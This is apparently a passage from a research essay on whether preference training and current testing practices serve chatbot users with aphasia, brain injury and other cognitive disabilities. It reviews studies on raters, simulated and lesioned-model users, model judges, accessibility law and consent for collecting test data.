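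Another solution is to change what raters see. In ordinary preference training, raters compare a finished answer with a clarifying question without seeing what the question leads to, which gives the answer an advantage. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method in which raters also see what the model writes after the user replies, and judge the question by that result. If the question and the direct answer lead to equally good results, the method favors the direct answer, to prevent unnecessary questions.

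That rule makes sense when replying is the main effort, but reading can also take effort. One person with aphasia might prefer answering a yes/no question and reading two relevant sentences to reading a full page that contains them, while another might find the question harder than the page. The rule counts both cases as ties and chooses the direct answer for both people.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, found that performance often stopped improving or declined as the number of questions grew, while the burden on the user increased. The users in that study and in *STaR-GATE* were simulated, and simulated users don't get tired. A training method that rewards only the information gained could favor "Tell me about your symptoms" over "Does it hurt when you eat?", because a fluent simulated user answers the first fully. The second question is better for a person who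 can reliably answer only yes or no. The reward would have to account for the effort of replying as well as the information gained.

### When the majority's taste helps

Some disabled users like the structured answers that preference training encourages, so raters who reward structure may be helping them without intending to. The autistic workers in Jang's study liked GPT-4's numbered steps and were mostly put off by follow-up questions, and users with ADHD often ask ChatGPT to break tasks into steps. Lists and headings can also help people with dyslexia find their place.

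Disabled users therefore do not all have the same preferences. In the invented example, the 5% who preferred the short reply with a question might include people with aphasia, while many autistic raters might have sided with the majority. A chatbot that asked everyone more questions and removed most of its formatting would disadvantage a different group.

Tuning also makes models follow instructions, including those about style. In NDBench, recent models adapted to a stated profile, so users who can describe their needs, or have someone do so for them, can change much of the model's default behavior. People who can write only a few words may benefit most from a system that turns a short request into a full answer, provided that it interprets the request correctly.

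Any disadvantage would probably fall mainly on people who need something different from the default and can't easily ask for it. That group probably includes many people with aphasia, dementia or intellectual disability, and people with brain injury who don't notice when a conversation has gone wrong.

### Whose ratings should count?

Hiring raters with these conditions is only a limited solution. If 5% of the population has a certain need, a perfectly representative panel will still outvote them. What to do about this depends on why developers consult raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, which have different consequences for a rater with aphasia who prefers a short reply.

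- **Extension:** Raters apply the developer's own standards to cases that the developer has no time to judge. If the developer considers the long answer better, the rater has made a mistake, and the developer may correct the rating.
- **Evidence:** Raters provide information about some fact. On the question of whether people with aphasia can use a reply, this rater knows more than most others, so the developer should give the rating more weight.
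- **Authority:** Raters help decide how the chatbot should behave because they represent the public. The panel must then be representative, and a developer may need to weight groups separately so that the majority doesn't decide everything.

Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing the appropriate approach for each. For these users, that could mean asking experts whether an answer is accurate and asking people with aphasia whether they can use it. A single question about which answer is better combines accuracy and usability, so raters can prefer an accurate answer that these users can't read.

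Some judgments shouldn't depend on a vote. *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark for harms to disabled people, suggests separating replies that a model should never produce from those whose acceptability depends on preference and community norms. Mocking someone's broken sentences clearly belongs in the first category, while the right length for an answer is a matter of preference and norms.

Quality checks could also remove the raters whom a developer has just recruited. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They propose excluding ratings that reflect no real preference, or giving them less weight. Demographic and psychological traits were weak predictors of inconsistency, but the study doesn't report on people with brain injury. Someone with a brain injury might score the same answer 80 in the morning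 and 50 when tired, yet need short replies both times. The change in score would show how fatigue affects their reading, and a consistency filter would discard that information.

### A direct test

To test the hypothesis, researchers would need two versions of one model, saved immediately before and after preference training. Both should already be instruction-tuned, because a model that isn't may not answer. Some research groups have released such pairs, including the Llama 7B models that Shaikh and colleagues tested in 2023, though a current model would be better.

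People with one condition, such as aphasia, would write messages about things they wanted to know. With a helper, each person would also produce a clear rewording and confirm that it said what they meant. Both versions of the model would reply to both messages. If a model asked a question, the writer would answer it and judge the reply that followed, since a question has little value until it is answered. The writers would not know which model produced each reply. They could hear the replies read aloud and respond by pointing, without having to write a justification.

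The table gives invented results for the share of replies that the writers could understand and use.

| Message | Before preference training | After preference training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear version | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Writer's own version | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

In this case, preference training would have helped with both kinds of message, but less with the writers' own, so the gap between the two would have grown from 10 points to 30. If the last score had been 30% instead of 50%, the training would have made the model worse at handling the writers' own messages. The hypothesis could mean either result. The first would justify adding atypical messages to the training, while the second would be a reason not to release the tuned model to these users until its developers had fixed it.

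Some fragments may contain too little information for anyone to answer well, which could also explain a smaller gain without any fault in the training. Trained conversation partners could reply to the same messages to show how well they can be answered. If their replies were much better than the tuned model's, missing information would not fully explain the smaller gain.

The experiment would still not show whether the raters were the cause. To find out, the researchers would have to repeat the preference training from the same starting point, once with the usual raters and once with raters who have aphasia, using the same prompts and pairs of answers. If the second model served people with aphasia no better than the first, the cause would be something else, perhaps pretraining or a lack of fragmented messages among the prompts.

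## Why are these users seldom tested for, and how could they be?

An experiment like that needs messages from people with aphasia, and companies that build chatbots seldom seem to collect them. In interviews, developers mostly haven't thought of testing with disabled people, or have nobody assigned to it, no money for it or no way to find participants, though few object to it.

### Somebody else's job

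Rizvi and colleagues asked 16 creators of human-like chatbots and robots about accessibility. Twelve had not considered what neurodivergent users in particular might need. Participants who had thought about accessibility mostly had physical disabilities or users in other countries in mind. One had made a bot suitable for color-blind people but said of neurodivergent users, "it's not something I consider." Even one of the two neurodivergent participants had no answer when asked about accommodations for such users.

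Three participants guessed at neurodivergent users' needs without having studied them. One left out humor in case these users misunderstood it, and another assumed such users would need a robot to motivate them. The third expected, perhaps correctly, that the company's chatbot would suit them because it tolerated spelling mistakes, a feature meant for employees who spoke English as a second language.

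The most common obstacle, named by six participants, was their organization's priorities. Others mentioned money, time or technical difficulties. Several who worked on the models thought accessibility was another team's job. "We weren't UI people; we were ML people," one said, meaning that the team worked on machine learning, not the user interface.

*Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem inside one large technology company, where the researchers also worked. They interviewed 25 people who developed or reviewed AI products. Most of the examples concern vision, hearing or physical differences, but the obstacles would affect users with cognitive disabilities too.

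The company's accessibility guidelines dealt mainly with screens and buttons, while its separate responsible AI guidelines dealt mainly with what models produce. Reviewers of model output concentrated on gender, race and religion, and one said disability "was never a focus area." Another had no clear rule for when an accessibility problem was serious enough to report. Product teams used models that other teams had built, so they could disagree about who had to fix a problem. Reorganizations and layoffs then removed some of the experts they would have asked.

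Recruitment was another obstacle. One manager's team aimed for 10% of the people in its studies to have a disability, or two people in a study of 20. With so many kinds of disability, a study of that size could easily include nobody with aphasia or a brain injury. The standard screening form had only three questions, too few to find people with a particular condition. Another participant had planned research with employees who used assistive technology, but approval took so long that the team moved on.

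Some of the missing data may have been collected and then discarded. A data scientist analyzing speech recordings found some of them unintelligible. A coworker said they probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this, and there was no plan for such recordings, so the data scientist left them out. A company that routinely cleans its data this way removes the best evidence that its product fails these users. They may also be unable to complain if they have to give feedback through the product itself.

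### What standards and laws require

Developers also have few rules to test against. The best-known standard is the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Moharana and colleagues point out that WCAG gives no guidance on making a model's output accessible.

WCAG does deal with some cognitive barriers. At the middle of its three levels, the current version, 2.2, requires that people be able to log in without remembering a password or solving a puzzle unaided. But it requires an easier version of difficult text only at the strictest level, which laws rarely impose. The W3C also publishes voluntary advice on cognitive and learning disabilities, which recommends clear words and short blocks of text.

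The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers products and services including smartphones, online shops and consumer banking. It doesn't list chatbots, but one that is part of a bank's service would presumably have to meet the requirements for banking. One of these is that information must be no harder than B2 (upper intermediate) on the European scale for language learners, a level many people with aphasia would still find difficult.

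In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their practices for disabled customers. In 2024 the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1, an older version of the guidelines, for the websites and apps of state and local governments. None of these provisions requires a developer to check whether a model understands someone who writes in fragments.

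### What models leave out

Models' answers about disability are uneven too. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) put 35 general questions to 17 models, such as how to make workplaces more accessible. GPT-4.1 then checked which of nine categories of disability each answer covered. The table shows averages calculated from the paper's per-model results.

| Category, with the paper's examples | Answers that covered it |
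|---|---|
| Vision | 84% |
| Mobility | 81% |
| Hearing | 74% |
| Sensory processing and cognition (autism, ADHD) | 56% |
| Learning (dyslexia) | 55% |
| Neurological (epilepsy, Parkinson's disease) | 51% |
| Mental health (depression, anxiety) | 43% |
| Genetic and developmental (Down syndrome) | 26% |
| Speech | 24% |

Few answers went into detail about the less visible disabilities. GPT-4.1 gave several specific suggestions for people with vision impairments in 12 of 35 cases. No model did this more than once for speech disabilities, and none did it for genetic and developmental conditions. The category descriptions don't mention aphasia, brain injury or dementia.

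The scoring rewards answers that list many groups, though, and the researchers cut answers off at 512 tokens, a few hundred words. A useful short answer about ramps and doorways would score poorly. When a prompt named all nine categories and told four of the models to cover each where relevant, their coverage rose by only 3 to 5 percentage points, perhaps partly because of the length limit.

The audit tests what models say about disabled people, not how models reply to them, so it is indirect evidence about the users discussed here. For example, a model could recommend speech-generating devices for the workplace and still misread messages written with them.

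### Retelling Cinderella is not asking for help

Researchers who want to test models on real aphasic language usually use AphasiaBank, which is large for a collection of its kind. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used 744 retellings of Cinderella by 353 people with aphasia, and 408 explanations, by 281 people, of how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Some types of aphasia are much rarer in the collection than others. Only 30 of the people who retold Cinderella had Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense.

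These tasks make speakers easy to compare, but they leave out most of what happens in a chat with an assistant. The listener already knows the story, and the speaker doesn't need anything from the listener or have to correct a wrong answer. By contrast, someone asking a chatbot about a benefits letter has to supply facts that only they know and notice if the reply is about something else.

Results from one kind of speech may not carry over to another. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* found that measures of the same speakers' language differed between storytelling and other tasks. It also cites earlier research in which people with more severe aphasia spoke more similarly across tasks, so a set task may be a better guide to how they talk elsewhere than it is for people with milder aphasia. AphasiaBank includes personal stories, such as accounts of the speaker's stroke.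 These are closer to ordinary conversation, but they are still told to an interviewer who is there to listen.

AphasiaBank's recordings are available on request under a license that excludes commercial use, according to *SpeechDx* (2026), a benchmark that includes some of them. Restricting access is reasonable because the recordings contain people's voices and medical histories, but it also makes it harder for a company to test a product on them before release.

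### Models that play the user

Real conversations are scarce, so many researchers have a language model play the user, as Laban's team did with its split-up requests. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep up such a role. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were given descriptions, drawn from diagnostic criteria, of people with strong, moderate or few ADHD traits.

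Each of the seven models talked in character for 18 turns with a neutral partner, and at three points it filled in an ADHD questionnaire as its character. Three of the models, Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, also rated each character's behavior on the observer's version of the questionnaire. Both scales run from 0 to 36. For characters with strong traits, the self-ratings barely changed between the sixth turn and the last, but the observer ratings fell by 3.5 points. GPT-5.1's fell by 5.5 and Claude's by 1.6.

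The self-ratings are therefore a poor check on whether a model is still in character. In a separate experiment, models with no assigned character rated themselves 14.7 on average, but observers rated their stories about a working day only 2.2.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the decline. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with moderate or strong ADHD traits in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. In some conditions, the model received reminders of its role during the conversation. The table gives average observer ratings, on a scale of 0 to 54, for four of the six conditions.

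| Help during the conversation | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full description repeated at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| New instruction about the behavior that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Leins and colleagues report that the tailored instructions slowed the decline by 87%. That figure excludes the early part of the conversation, before any instruction could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the average still fell by more than a quarter.

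These scores have no human baseline. A real student might also show fewer signs of ADHD once the talk moves on from lost homework, so some of the decline could be realistic. The questionnaire measures symptoms rather than how a person writes, which is a bigger problem for testing chatbots. A model can describe being distracted in neat, well-ordered sentences. Leins and colleagues cite a study in which teachers who had tutored simulated students found the students' language too complex for real learners and their emotional responses lacking.

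If a simulated user starts to write more like a typical user as the conversation goes on, the chatbot's task may get easier when a real conversation would get harder. Simulated users can still expose some faults with little effort. If a chatbot can't handle a request that a simulated user splits into five tidy pieces, it is unlikely to do better with someone who also has trouble finding words.

### Models damaged to write like patients

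Another way to produce impaired language is to damage a model, for example by setting some of its internal numbers to zero. Most researchers who do this want to learn how models or brains organize language, and they study the model's own failures rather than how well it understands anyone else.

In *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) adapted a clinical test for use on damaged language models, because the usual aphasia tests require pictures, speech or gestures. The model must answer prompts such as "Tell me about your first job", choose between words, answer yes/no questions and repeat phrases exactly. Raters check its longer answers for 19 features of aphasia, including wrong words and abandoned sentences.

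In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) propose using damaged models as stand-ins for people with aphasia to test ideas for therapy. They trained two small models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which parts contributed most to the learning. They then disabled up to 2% of those parts in the original models. A model with damage linked to Wernicke's aphasia produced "You are not an AI model" in response to "How are you today?"

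Scores on a text version of a standard aphasia test fell as the damage to the models increased. The undamaged models write fluent English, yet they scored only 94.0 to 94.8 out of 100, barely above the aphasia cutoff of 93.8. This casts doubt on whether the adapted test measures in models what the original measures in patients.

Direct comparisons with patients are less encouraging. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared 112,426 answers from five damaged models with 6,000 AphasiaBank responses. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but the mix and overall frequency differed greatly from those in people. All five models were small, with about a billion parameters each.

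In October 2026, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reported some success in making 11 models produce aphasic text by switching off parts of them. To guide their search for those parts, the researchers used a classifier, a program trained to label text, that distinguished aphasic speech from what they call "model scrambles", such as stray brackets and endless loops. In 54 of 66 attempts, they found damage that produced the intended kind of text. One model's version of Cinderella became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." However, damage chosen to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia on one task produced the same type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts.

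The same researchers also left models intact and pushed their internal activity in the direction that separates patients' transcripts from other people's. This carried over better to new prompts, where at least one of two experts recognized the intended type in about 64% of the answers that weren't scrambled.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, compared a damaged model with 88 patients on a test of naming 175 pictures. For six of eight kinds of response, including correct answers and errors such as "dog" for "cat", the pictures that were hard for patients tended to be hard for the model too, with moderate correlations of 0.32 to 0.50. The correlations were not significant for real words that sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat", or for invented words unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues had predicted this because the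 model assembles words from pieces of spelling and has no stage for choosing sounds.

A test set made from damaged models would therefore have too few realistic sound errors, which are common in some types of aphasia. It would also have no answer key, because there is no speaker who can say whether an interpretation is right. A person who says "He book table" means something by it, even if nobody else can work it out. The rule-based fragments that van Vaals and colleagues made are also unrealistic, but each one comes with its original sentence.

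### Who checks the judge?

Many of these studies use language models as judges because experts are slow and expensive. Pittman and colleagues report that in an earlier project, two trained raters took about five months to mark the informative words in roughly 560 speech samples from 47 people. A model can do such work in hours, but the results are useful only if its judgments are sound.

Three of the studies compared their judges with human experts. The table uses each study's own measure, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

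| What the model judged | Model with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD traits in 20 stories | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Features of aphasia in short texts | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Type of impairment in models' answers | 55% | 80% |

The ADHD result is less impressive than it looks because models had written the stories to show strong, moderate or few traits, which made them easy to tell apart. The experts didn't check the longer conversations, where agreement among the three model judges fell from 0.83 at the sixth turn to 0.69 at the eighteenth.

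The model did almost as well as an expert on the features of aphasia, but the experts seldom agreed with one another. Averaging the same results another way gives 0.794 for the model and 0.061 for the experts. Roll and colleagues reject those figures because that method gives the model full credit for features that never occurred in the sample.

In the last row, the judge scored only 55%, even though matching either of two experts counted as correct. The specially trained classifier reached 65%. The judge identified only 23 of the 77 answers that the experts called scrambles, so a researcher who used it to collect aphasia-like text could end up with a lot of machine noise.

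Researchers sometimes check a model judge only against another model. Dash and colleagues report good agreement between GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 72B on which disabilities an answer covered (a kappa of 0.71) and somewhat less on how detailed it was (0.63). But two models can make the same mistake. GPT-4.1 had also written the first draft of the questions, and its answers received the highest coverage score.

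Experts judge a model's replies better than a second model does, but only the person who wrote a message knows whether the reply answered what they meant.

### What a usable collection would need

A better test set would start with things people want to do, such as finding out about a medicine or complaining about a delivery. Participants would use a chatbot for these over several turns, in whatever way they normally communicate. The collection should have these features:

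- **The original input:** It keeps misspellings, pauses and abandoned words, along with any changes made by speech recognition or predictive text.
- **The intended meaning:** Soon after each message, a trained conversation partner helps the writer confirm what they meant. "I'm not sure" is an acceptable answer.
- **The result:** The writer shows whether they could use the reply, for example by pointing to a picture.
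- **Other people's help:** If a relative supplies a word or presses a button, the record says so.
- **A range of people:** It includes severe aphasia, brain injury, dementia and intellectual disability, and people who use AAC.

Consent is harder to get right for people's own messages than for a retelling of Cinderella. A person may mention a diagnosis, a debt or a neighbor's name, and once a company has trained a model on those words, it can't easily remove them. A standard consent form would also exclude many of the people whose messages matter most.

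The techniques of supported conversation could help here. A researcher could explain one point at a time, with a few written key words and a picture, and then check understanding in two ways. A reply of "okay" would not be enough to confirm understanding, as Hinckley and Jayes's example of Terry shows. To check that someone understands who will see their messages, the researcher could ask them to pick the right people from a set of pictures, and later ask a yes/no question whose correct answer is "no".

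People should also be able to agree to one use and refuse another. Someone might let a university test chatbots on their messages but not let a company train on them, or share their text but not their voice. For people with memory problems, the researcher could ask again at each session and leave a card that shows how to withdraw. If a person can't make the decision even with this help, the law may allow someone else to consent for them, but the researcher should still stop if the person seems unwilling.

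The institution that collected the messages could keep them and test models that developers submit, returning only the scores and a few examples that the writers had agreed to publish. This would protect the writers' privacy and keep the messages out of training data. The writers would have to judge each new model's replies, or the institution would need a model judge that it had checked against their earlier judgments.
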